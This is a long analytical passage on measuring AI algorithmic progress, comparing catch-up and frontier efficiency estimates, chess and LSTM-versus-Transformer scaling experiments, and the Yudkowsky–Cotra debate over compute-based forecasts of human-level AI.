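Once one developer has reached a given level of ability, others usually find a way to reach it with less training compute. Aaron Scher estimated how quickly this happens in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He combined Epoch's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of thirteen scores on the index, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line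 to them to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach that score fell.

The median rate was 16-fold a year. The average, weighted towards the scores Scher trusted more, was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. He called this a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. His overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

The rates at individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. According to Scher's full post, the highest rate comes from a record that began with Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less training compute. Grok 3 had probably used a lot of computation for what it could do, since AI methods can't have improved tenfold in a week. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example: GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the computation.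 Over a year, that rate would compound to a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

One critic suspected that the result depended entirely on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection. Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one was better and had used about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year.

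Still, tracking the model that used the least computation to reach each score tends to favor models whose computation has been underestimated. It also favors models that did well by chance, and with more models coming out each year, the lowest computation found would fall somewhat even if AI methods stayed the same. Data from Mertens and colleagues show how much the choice of models can matter. Among major developers, the computation needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years, or at least fivefold a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or at least fiftyfold a year. The same dataset gave a yearly rate of 3.5-fold for shared progress.

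Scher's critic also pointed out that developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks, and that some test questions leak into the training data. Both make later models look more efficient than they are. But Scher and the critic made similar forecasts. For one high score, Scher predicted that the record would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026. The critic predicted about 13-fold, but still argued that a fall in the record overstates real progress.

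### Can anyone find the improvements?

None of these statistical estimates shows which improvements produced the gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated this by training small language models with and without well-known improvements and measuring how much extra computation the models needed when one was missing.

Multiplying the separate gains gave a total of 21.7-fold, but using all the improvements together gave a gain of only 7.9-fold because some of them overlap. Even including published estimates for better data and other changes that could not be tested, the total gain was below 100-fold. The rate in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

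Gundlach and colleagues could explain most of the difference only by concluding that some improvements save a larger share of computation in larger training runs. On that basis, they estimated that efficiency rose 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. They extrapolated from very small experiments to training runs many thousands of times larger, so their estimate is not much more reliable than the statistical estimates.

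### Why do the estimates differ?

The table converts the rates to yearly factors. A factor of 2 means that the computation needed for the same result halves in a year.

| Study | What it measures | Yearly factor (range) | Halving time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, 2013 | Six fields of computing | 1.2–1.4, if hardware doubles every two years | 24–48 |
| Koch and colleagues, 2022 | Linear programs | 1.1 | 72 |
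| Koch and colleagues, 2022 | Mixed-integer programs | 1.2 | 40 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Training to AlexNet's score | 1.7 | 16 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training for image recognition | 2.5 (1.4–8) | 9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training to predict text | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | 8.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known improvements to language models | 2.1 | 11 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by developers | 3.5 | 7 |
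| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models | 6 (1–50) | 5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models with the best methods | 9 (3–40) | 4 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up with earlier models | 16 | 3 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up with earlier models | 57 | 2 |

Fichte and colleagues are missing because they compared software with hardware without calculating a rate.

The largest difference is between progress at the frontier and catching up. A developer who is catching up already knows that the goal is possible and can often learn from an existing model. In distillation, for example, a small model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. The gain looks thirtyfold only because the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also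 doesn't help anyone build the first model with a new ability. For this reason, Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their 2025 estimate. Scher included them because a developer who is catching up can use any existing model.

In the earlier worked example, the AlexNet rate gave a wait of 23 years. The median catch-up rate would give only six, but it is the wrong rate to use here because it is much less useful for predicting when the first developer will build human-level AI than for estimating how soon a second could afford it after that.

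Most estimates also count only the main stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study explicitly leaves out post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason step by step. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times more training compute. Scher's scores include that gain, but his compute figures mostly leave out post-training, so his method understates how much compute it took to train recent models.

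Reasoning models also use more computation when they answer. The newer Alibaba model in Scher's comparison cost far less to train than the older one, but more to use, because it wrote much longer answers. The price per word is therefore a poor guide to the cost of completing a task. Scher found that the price of a given amount of text from models with the same score had fallen by a median of 37-fold a year. A study he cites found that the full cost of running benchmarks had fallen only five- to tenfold a year.

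Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and competition between companies. After removing both effects, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates the gain from algorithms at 3.2-fold a year for a set of difficult science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with nearly the same halving time: 8 months from Epoch, 6 months from a guess by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and 7.5 months from the study of benchmark costs. Epoch's estimate is for the computation needed for training, while the benchmark study's is for the price of using a finished model. Either could change without the other, so the similar figures do not confirm the threefold gain in training. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives a similar warning about comparing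 the AlexNet result with the falling cost of running models.

Better data may explain much of what people call algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithmic efficiency had grown tenfold a year, the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Epoch AI suspects that most of the gain came from choosing, cleaning and artificially generating training text. Gundlach and colleagues note, however, that most older collections of web text differ in efficiency by no more than a factor of three. If data explain the rest, the gain probably came from newer material, such as text that other models wrote. Forecasts of further progress therefore depend on whether the gains come from new ideas or from a supply of good text and of models to write it.

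Publications in 2026 still give very different figures, depending on which studies they cite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a two- to sixfold gain a year, from a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a 3- to 60-fold gain. Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of tenfold for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Its author says the guess might change from day to day. Even the lower end of that interval is faster than Cotra assumed.

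## Can algorithmic progress be separated from hardware progress?

Algorithmic progress can be separated from hardware progress if we specify the task, the amount of computation and the years of the methods being compared. Changing any of these can change whether hardware or algorithms contributed more. Progress in each also contributed to progress in the other, so even a perfect measurement of both wouldn't show what would have happened if only one had improved.

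### The chess experiment

In 1995 the program Fritz won the World Computer Chess Championship. Paul Christiano wanted to know how much more cheaply a team could have won with later software, and how much more cheaply with later hardware. Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, ran the tests, and Christiano reported the results in a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue.

With software about twenty years newer, a team could have won while spending about a fiftieth of what the winner spent on computing. With the old software and modern hardware, it could have spent well under a thousandth. These savings amount to about 5.6 doublings from software and at least ten from hardware. Christiano concluded that, by this measure, software had been several times less important than hardware, even though investment in software had grown much faster.

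He then pointed out that the ranking reverses if the target is the 2015 standard of play. Software then matters far more, because nobody could make a 1995 program play that well just by giving it more computation.

The hardware gain is the same in both comparisons because a modern dollar buys over a thousand times as many operations as a dollar did in 1995, whatever program one runs. The software gain is the computation the old program needs to reach a given standard, divided by what the new program needs, so it depends on the standard. It is 50 at the 1995 standard and vastly larger at the 2015 standard, because each doubling of speed adds less to a program's strength than the one before, and the old program reaches these diminishing returns much sooner.

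Hippke's own posts show how the gap between programs changes with the speed of the computer. They use Elo ratings, in which a player with a 200-point lead should score about three points out of four. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish 8 is rated about 3,400 on a computer that performs 100,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). Its rating falls below 3,000 at a few thousand MIPS, and below 2,850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov, at 68 MIPS.

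An ordinary personal computer could run at that speed in 1994. IBM needed its supercomputer Deep Blue to beat Kasparov in 1997, but *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* concludes that IBM would not have needed one with Stockfish. Hippke estimates that the better software is worth about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation. On the slower computers of the 1980s, the advantage of better software shrinks, because no program can do much with so little computation.

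Estimates of how much chess software improved depend on which program is used for comparison. Christiano's factor of 50 comes from a comparison with Fritz, and he noted that the factor would be much larger in a comparison with Deep Blue.

He also deliberately chose Stockfish 8 over newer programs, which use neural networks that have to be trained before they can play. Their strength comes partly from computation done during development, and a test that counts only the computation used during play would attribute all of their strength to software.

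Charlie Steiner, another commenter, suggested a rough formula for what was going on. Suppose a program's rating grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of its computing power, and better software adds a fixed amount each year. If computing power grows exponentially with time *t*, then, ignoring constants:

*rating* = log(*t*) + *t*

Hardware then adds 1/*t* per year and software adds 1, so hardware contributes more before *t* = 1 and software contributes more afterwards. Steiner warned that he was guessing and that other problems probably behave differently. Still, his formula shows how the larger contributor can differ between decades even when both trends stay steady.

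### Gains that grow with scale

Many estimates of algorithmic progress assume that a better method saves the same share of computation in every training run. Evidence from chess suggests that this assumption is often wrong, and one can work out the consequences for neural networks if it is.

Suppose a model's error falls as *C*⁻ᵃ under an old method and as *C*⁻ᵇ under a new one, where *C* is training compute and *b* is larger than *a*. To match a new model trained with compute *C*, a developer using the old method needs some larger amount *C*′, such that:

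(*C*′)⁻ᵃ = *C*⁻ᵇ, so *C*′ = *C*^(*b*/*a*)

The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

*gain* = *C*′ / *C* = *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1)

If *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.06, the exponent is 0.06/0.05 − 1, or 0.2. A 100,000-fold rise in compute then multiplies the gain by 100,000^0.2, which is ten. Even if developers discover nothing new and just use the same method in larger runs, anyone who measures efficiency against the old method will find that algorithms have become ten times better.

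This also means there is more than one way to divide the credit. If we measure compute so that both methods give an error of 1 when *C* is 1, a field that changes its method and increases its compute 100,000-fold sees its error fall from 1 to 0.50.

If the method changes first, the error stays the same, because the two methods are equally good at that scale, and the extra compute then accounts for the whole improvement. If the compute increases first, the error falls to 0.56 under the old method, and changing the method then lowers it to 0.50. In that case, on a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for five sixths of the improvement and the method for one sixth. Both calculations are correct, and the data give no reason to prefer either order.

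### LSTMs and Transformers

The clearest evidence for such gains in AI comes from Gundlach and colleagues. In experiments with small language models, they could explain only a small part of the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

They first removed well-known improvements from a small Transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. Most of the gains were modest. The network needed 17% more compute with an older activation function (the rule by which an artificial neuron responds to its input). It needed 44% more with an older way of encoding each word's position in a sentence, 87% more with a normalization step in its original place, and 67% more with a worse optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network during training. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

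Then they tested whether gains grow with scale. They trained three kinds of network on the same web text:

- a modern Transformer
- a "retro" Transformer, with four components put back to roughly what they were in 2017
- an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced, which reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward

The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of network, since a badly tuned LSTM would have made the Transformer look better than it was. They then subtracted the part of the error that no model can remove and fitted a power law to the rest.

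The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. By the formula above, the Transformer's advantage grows roughly as *C*^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a fairly high error to 29-fold at a lower one. The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so the later improvements seem to save about the same share of compute at every scale.

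The second scale-dependent gain came from correcting earlier advice. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more training text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, a rule now named after their model Chinchilla. The older advice wasted little compute in the range Kaplan had tested, but more and more in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas, and they concede that nobody knows which rule many developers were following.

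Extending the curves to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives these totals:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold | 8.5 |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
| Improvements that save the same share at every scale | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 11.7 |

The first two changes account for 88% of the doublings. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, though, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, while Moore's law would make hardware 32 times as efficient in ten years. As in chess, then, whether hardware or algorithms improved more depends on the case considered. Hardware improved more at 10¹⁶ FLOP, but in a frontier training run algorithms improved about a hundred times more than hardware.

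The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the method used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that all use a *mixture of experts*, a design in which only part of the network works on each word. Compared with LSTMs, these models become about 63% more efficient each year, only because training compute grows about fourfold a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same models are always twice as efficient, so there is no growth in efficiency.

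### How far can one trust the extrapolation?

The finding that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs seems well supported within the range tested. Earlier work on speech by Droppo and Elibol suggested the same, although other studies had found that changing the architecture hardly affects the scaling exponent.

The factor of 3,360 is much less certain. If the gap between the two exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger than measured, the factor could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, even if the curves still pass through the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also spent far more time learning how to scale up Transformers than LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs might do better with better settings. They cite an older optimizer that was long considered unsuitable for Transformers, until a later study found settings that nearly closed the performance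 gap.

The paper's first version extended the forecast to the 2025 frontier. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same group, attributed 91% of the gains at that scale to the two scale-dependent changes. The revised figure is 88%, for 2023 and about a fifteenth of the compute. The share has been fairly stable, which is reassuring because it matters more to the argument than the total.

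Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might change as AI advances, gives a longer reply in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026). It accepts the main finding of Gundlach and colleagues and argues that they may even have understated it. They treated the mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. The two studies disagree badly about the size of the gain, since the larger estimate is for the smaller scale, but both find that the gain grows with compute.

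Using the paper's earlier figures, Forethought also calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every thirteen months instead of about every seven. Almost all of that slower progress comes from the switch to Transformers.

These results are all about how well models predict text, which matters little in itself. Training models to reason step by step has probably improved their abilities more in recent years, and Forethought suspects that its benefits also depend on scale. The model tries a problem many times and learns from its successes, so a model too weak to ever succeed can't learn this way. Forethought's suspicion is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how the gain from this training changes with compute.

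Some improvements may help small training runs but hurt large ones. According to a paper that Forethought cites, removing poor-quality text from the training data helps in small runs, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

### What pays for the discovery of algorithms?

Researchers may have needed a lot of compute to find an algorithm in the first place. Dividing the credit between a given algorithm and a given amount of compute leaves this out.

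Robin Hanson asked why algorithms and hardware should improve at similar rates. Large companies produce chips by coordinating huge investments, while many algorithms come from a student or a small research group. Yet Grace's 2013 survey, as Hernandez and Brown report it, found broadly similar gains from each. If two such different activities improve at similar rates, one may be driving the other.

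Progress in algorithms may drive progress in hardware, since engineers need software to design modern chips and check them for faults. Hanson doubted this explanation. It seems unlikely to account for most of Moore's law, because chipmakers also have to wait for advances in physics and chemistry.

Better hardware could drive progress in algorithms. Suppose that a simple method takes *n*² steps to solve a problem of size *n*, and a sophisticated one takes 1,000 × *n* steps. For a problem of size 100, the simple method is faster, needing 10,000 steps rather than 100,000. For a problem of size one million, the sophisticated method is a thousand times faster. As computers improve, people take on larger problems and start to need methods that would have been useless before. A steady rise in computing power can therefore produce a steady stream of apparent breakthroughs, some of which are old ideas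 that have become useful.

AI researchers also need compute to find out which ideas work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other training that never directly reached a product. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. If better methods save more compute in larger runs, researchers need large runs to notice them. An idea might even look harmful in a small test but prove valuable at a hundred times the scale.

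Developers also choose algorithms to suit their chips. A Transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which fits graphics processors that do thousands of calculations in parallel, while an LSTM has to take the words in order. A comparison that counts only operations leaves out this advantage. It also leaves out the benefit of FlashAttention, an algorithm that reorganizes a Transformer's calculations to save time without reducing the number of operations, so the speedup would look like hardware progress.

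### Can researchers replace compute?

Algorithmic progress would continue without new hardware if researchers could make up for a shortage of compute by thinking harder. Otherwise, it would slow down soon after hardware progress did. Economists would try to settle this by estimating how *substitutable* compute and research effort are, meaning how much of one a company can give up for more of the other without slowing its research.

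Whitfill and Wu tried to do this in 2025, using changes in the relative price of research labour and compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive. The data don't help much, because labour and compute have been growing together. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. When a company doubles its researchers and its chips at about the same time, no one can tell from its results which increase mattered.

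An experiment could separate algorithmic progress from hardware progress. The paper suggests that a company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of staff and compute, but notes that this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but better informed than most outsiders' guesses.

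By 2026 algorithmic progress had also begun to get harder to separate from hardware progress, because companies were using compute to do some of the researchers' work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that its own models used for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Any algorithmic improvement those models find also depends on the hardware used to run them.

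So far, AI agents seem to work best for finding easy improvements. METR measured how much they could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and returns to spending on them fell much more slowly. On this task, at least, compute could replace some research labour but soon stopped being a good substitute. Many people had already worked on this narrow problem, so agents might do better or worse on problems that fewer people have studied.

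### Shulman, Kosoy and Xu

Readers of Yudkowsky's dialogue argued over much the same question in 2021. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, replied to Carl Shulman that his case for focusing on hardware didn't justify ignoring research labour. The amount of research labour affects how fast algorithms improve. Even if the number of researchers in a field stays constant, they still make discoveries every year, so algorithms keep improving.

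Shulman agreed that if labour and compute had always risen together, nobody could tell their effects apart, but he thought there was enough other evidence to do so. Researchers had run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. They could also look at sudden changes in hardware, such as the end of Dennard scaling (the trend that had let chips run faster as their transistors shrank) or the point when scientists could first use graphics chips for general computing. He thought this evidence tended to show that hardware had contributed more to progress, particularly if one also credits hardware with the software it made possible.

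The argument depends heavily on that last condition. If we credit hardware for every algorithm that needed fast chips, hardware will get most of the credit for modern AI by definition.

Kosoy found the conclusion hard to reconcile with obvious examples. She asked whether any reasonable advantage in compute would let alpha-beta pruning, the classic search method of chess programs, match the Go program AlphaGo. She asked the same about support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, on modern image recognition, and about chatbots like the 1960s program ELIZA competing with GPT-3.

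Mark Xu, another commenter, offered a model that allowed for both views. In it, extra compute helps each algorithm a lot within a certain range, and above that range the returns fall steeply. A new algorithm may be only slightly better than an old one within the old one's range. Its main benefit is that it keeps improving with more compute after the old one has stopped. New algorithms therefore let performance keep rising with compute much as before.

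This fits chess well, and would explain why Christiano's ranking reverses. It fits the later LSTM experiments less closely. The LSTM was already less efficient at the smallest scales, and its error kept falling as compute grew, along a shallower curve, instead of leveling off.

Kosoy described two implications of Xu's model. If compute determines the pace of progress, researchers must nearly always find a suitable algorithm soon after the hardware for it becomes available. And if performance rises smoothly with compute from one algorithm to the next, very different methods must happen to lie on the same curve. She found that suspicious and asked why it should be true.

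Her objection also applies to Cotra's forecast, which states its requirement in FLOP "with 2020 methods" and then assumes that better methods will reduce it. Xu defended this by arguing that each year's methods convert into 2020 methods at a fairly predictable rate. Kosoy asked what this conversion could mean if 2020 methods would stop improving before they reached human level, since no realistic amount of compute would then let them match better methods.

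Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later helped found AI Futures, answered that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough even with 2020 methods. Kosoy replied that she had asked what the quantity meant, not how much compute it would take. Kokotajlo's answer gives the unit a meaning only if 2020 methods would have kept working over many more orders of magnitude of compute, which was the point in dispute.

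### What can a forecaster do with the split?

Some questions about the split between hardware and algorithms have definite answers. If a chess team in 1995 had had the next twenty years of software improvements, it could have won with about a fiftieth of the computing budget. Researchers can try to measure something similar for AI, such as how much an advantage in secret algorithms would help one developer if everyone had the same chips.

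A forecaster who expects compute and research to keep growing as they have may hardly need to separate algorithmic progress from hardware progress, because only the sum of the growth rates matters in the formula for the date of human-level AI. If the forecaster credits algorithms with half a doubling a year that came from larger training runs, the sum stays the same as long as they subtract it from the growth rate for compute.

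However, the rate of algorithmic progress has to use the same starting methods as the compute requirement. Cotra's requirement assumes the methods of 2020, when leading language models were already Transformers. Most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues found is the growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs. Cotra's requirement already includes that advantage, so adding it to the forecast would count it twice.

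There is still a case that progress has been fast since 2020. Mertens and colleagues found a yearly gain of about 3.5-fold for 2023 and 2024, which the switch away from LSTMs can't explain because it had ended long before. But better data, new kinds of training and gains that grow with scale could all have contributed, so the figure may not hold if compute grows more slowly.

The split is least help with the question that people most want it to answer, which is how fast AI would improve if training compute stopped growing. Forethought's figures suggest that algorithmic progress would have been about half as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an extreme model to show how it might stop altogether. In the usual model, capability is algorithmic quality *A* multiplied by training compute *T*. In the extreme one, it is:

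*capability* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable. Raising *A* to 1,000 adds nothing more until *T* also increases.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the historical record is a good guide to a world with limited compute. Developers may have found algorithms that work best in large runs because they expected to have ever larger runs. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute. If compute stopped growing, they would have a strong reason to look, as university researchers with few chips already do to some extent. Economists call this effect of incentives on innovation directed technical change.

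Forethought also sees arguments in both directions. Past progress at constant compute was slower than people thought, which suggests slower progress in future. But if each increase in scale makes a new set of algorithms worth finding, researchers who stop at a very large scale might have much more to discover than earlier researchers did at a small one.

The answer matters for proposals to limit AI by law. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so they would also restrict research on algorithms, though they admit this is normally a bad idea. If much of that fall depended on growing compute, a cap alone would hold for longer than they expect. A plan to let compute grow while holding algorithms back would be harder to sustain, because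 better algorithms can be easier to notice at larger scale. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a huge margin, so if nobody had discovered the Transformer yet, somebody probably would.

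## Do changes of paradigm defeat forecasts based on computing power?

Forecasters who treat better methods as a steady reduction in the compute needed assume that researchers will go on doing roughly what they do now, only with less compute. Yudkowsky thought this assumption would ruin any forecast made decades ahead. He expected a change of paradigm, in which researchers would switch to a different way of turning computation into ability, as they did when they moved from hand-written chess programs to trained neural networks. If he is right, nobody can know in advance how much computation the new way will need.

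### One graph out of three

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the date of AGI depends on three things. The first is how much computing power is available, which people can graph. The second is how much researchers know about intelligence and algorithms, which is much harder to measure. The third is how much computing power it would take to build AGI at each level of knowledge, and Yudkowsky thinks we know almost nothing about that.

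Knowledge mostly accumulates, so the amount of hardware needed to build AGI should fall while the amount available rises. Once the available hardware meets the requirement, somebody can build AGI. Yudkowsky thinks this is a good reason to expect AGI eventually, but a forecaster who knows only one of these trends can't tell when they will meet. He compares Moravec, who had studied chip trends and the retina in detail, to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there.

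Yudkowsky makes the same point with a joke, Moore's Law of Mad Science, which says that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Suppose the law is true and the cleverest people alive have an IQ of 190. If destroying the world currently takes an IQ of 200, somebody will be able to do it in fifteen years. If it takes an IQ of 250, that will take ninety years. The law gives only the rate, so the date depends on a made-up starting figure. He thinks Cotra's compute requirement is no better, and that averaging several guesses at it doesn't help.

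Because available compute grows exponentially, an error in the estimated compute requirement has a limited effect on the forecast date. In the earlier worked example, a tenfold error moved the date by only about four years. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore serious only if new methods can change the requirement by many factors of ten.

Yudkowsky gives an example on the biological forecasters' own terms. Someone in 1960 with an unlimited computer and no idea how to design a mind could have run an artificial version of evolution, which might have taken 10⁴³ operations. Researchers now know gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors. By Cotra's estimate, this lowers the requirement by a factor of about 10¹⁰. At 0.8 doublings a year, cheaper chips and ordinary algorithmic progress would take more than forty years to produce an equivalent gain.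 Yudkowsky doesn't trust either figure, and calls the comparison a clever argument for people who insist on starting from biology.

### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky argues that predicting when AGI will arrive from the number of operations the human brain performs is as silly as predicting that it will arrive once a computer can draw 20 watts, which is about what the brain uses. We can see that the comparison of watts is useless because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. We don't know how the brain uses computation, or how the first AGI will, and he thinks we would find an equally large difference if we did.

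A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once that a chip could do one after another. A fast chip can imitate parallel work step by step, but a slow parallel machine can't always imitate a long sequence of steps. Yudkowsky is therefore confident that a skilled designer could build a mind as capable as a person's with fewer operations per second than the brain uses.

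Karnofsky wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if watts had the same record as compute. AI would have to improve systematically as it used more power, and it would need to have shown insect-like abilities when it used about as much power as an insect. Its power use would have to be just now approaching the brain's, at about the time it began to recognize speech and images. There would also have to be no better measure available. He thought compute met these conditions.

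The comparison with insects is the weakest. Scott Alexander reports Cotra's judgment that DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft* used about as much computation as a honeybee and seemed about as impressive, but he asks what the two are supposed to be impressive at.

Karnofsky is more convincing about the general pattern, since AI progress has tracked compute and not watts in themselves. But a reliable link between compute and performance doesn't establish how much compute a human-level system needs. One of Alexander's readers gave an example where the brain was a poor guide. At one byte per synapse, storing the state of a brain would take 86 terabytes. GPT-3's parameters take up 0.35 terabytes, about 250 times less, yet the reader thought GPT-3 held more information than a person can learn. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that machines use such resources differently from brains, but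 it doesn't show that AGI needs less memory than a brain, because GPT-3 was far from human-level in other ways.

### Would the methods of 2006 have been enough?

Cotra's model already assumed that better methods halve the compute needed every two to three years, and Yudkowsky has his imaginary Open Philanthropy make this point. He replies that developers will take a different approach from the one she imagines, rather than a faster version of it, and that this approach "eats computing power in a different way".

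He then applies her assumption to the past. If the compute needed halves every 2.5 years, it halves 5.6 times in the fourteen years from 2006 to 2020, which makes methods about fifty times as efficient. So a developer with the methods of 2006 and fifty times as much compute should be able to match any AI of about 2020. In particular, 2006 methods should be enough to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute, and a network from before the Transformer should match GPT-2 with about twice its compute.

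Both claims look wrong. Hernandez and Brown thought an earlier game-playing program might easily need a thousand times more compute to play Go as well as AlphaGo. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, even tiny LSTMs needed 8 to 29 times as much compute as a modern Transformer, though some of that gap comes from improvements made after GPT-2.

Yudkowsky's test might show only that Cotra's rate was too slow. For several of the rates discussed earlier, the table gives the extra compute that 2006 methods would need to match 2020 methods.

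| Compute needed halves every | Extra compute for 2006 methods |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 25 times |
| 2.5 years | 48 times |
| 2 years | 128 times |
| 16 months (AlexNet study) | 1,450 times |
| 7.6 months (threefold yearly gain) | 4.8 million times |

It is much easier to believe that somebody could match AlphaGo with 2006 methods and several million times its compute. Researchers measured the threefold gain only from 2012, so applying it to 2006 is questionable. Still, the failure of a fifty-fold gain doesn't rule out a faster steady rate.

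Yudkowsky makes a better argument when he describes AI research at the time. In 2006 Netflix offered a million-dollar prize for better predictions of how its customers would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models of about half a dozen types. According to Yudkowsky, there was no standard way to get better results by using all that compute on one larger model, as someone trained today might expect, because wider neural networks didn't help much and deeper ones didn't work.

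If a method has stopped improving, extra compute cannot bring it up to a later standard, so no rate of efficiency gain can describe the difference between it and a newer method. The chess comparison ran into the same limit. I therefore think Yudkowsky's test counts against the idea of a single conversion rate between old and new methods, as well as against Cotra's choice of number.

### What does a compute requirement mean?

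Cotra answered in a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue that her model doesn't limit developers to existing methods. She defined the compute required for a task in a given year as the amount a team of good researchers would buy under the best plan it could come up with. The imagined team is about as large as AlphaGo's and has two to five years and unlimited money. She admitted that this definition was convoluted, but said it was the best she could do after about ten hours of thought.

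Under this definition, Cotra thought a good team could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more. She wasn't sure of the exact ratios.

Her definition makes Yudkowsky's test easier to pass, because a team that starts in 2006 can use whatever it invents by 2011. With unlimited computers, the team might well have learned to train deep networks, since the core of that method dates from the 1980s. But nobody could measure such a requirement, even afterwards, because it depends on what an imaginary team would have discovered.

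In another defence, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that Cotra's halving time is an average over many tasks, some of which have progressed much faster. He also thought that ordinary improvements were probably slower than one halving every 2.5 years, but that occasional breakthroughs were much faster and made the average faster than Cotra assumed. He agreed with Yudkowsky that Cotra's median date was too late, but still thought her framework was the best available.

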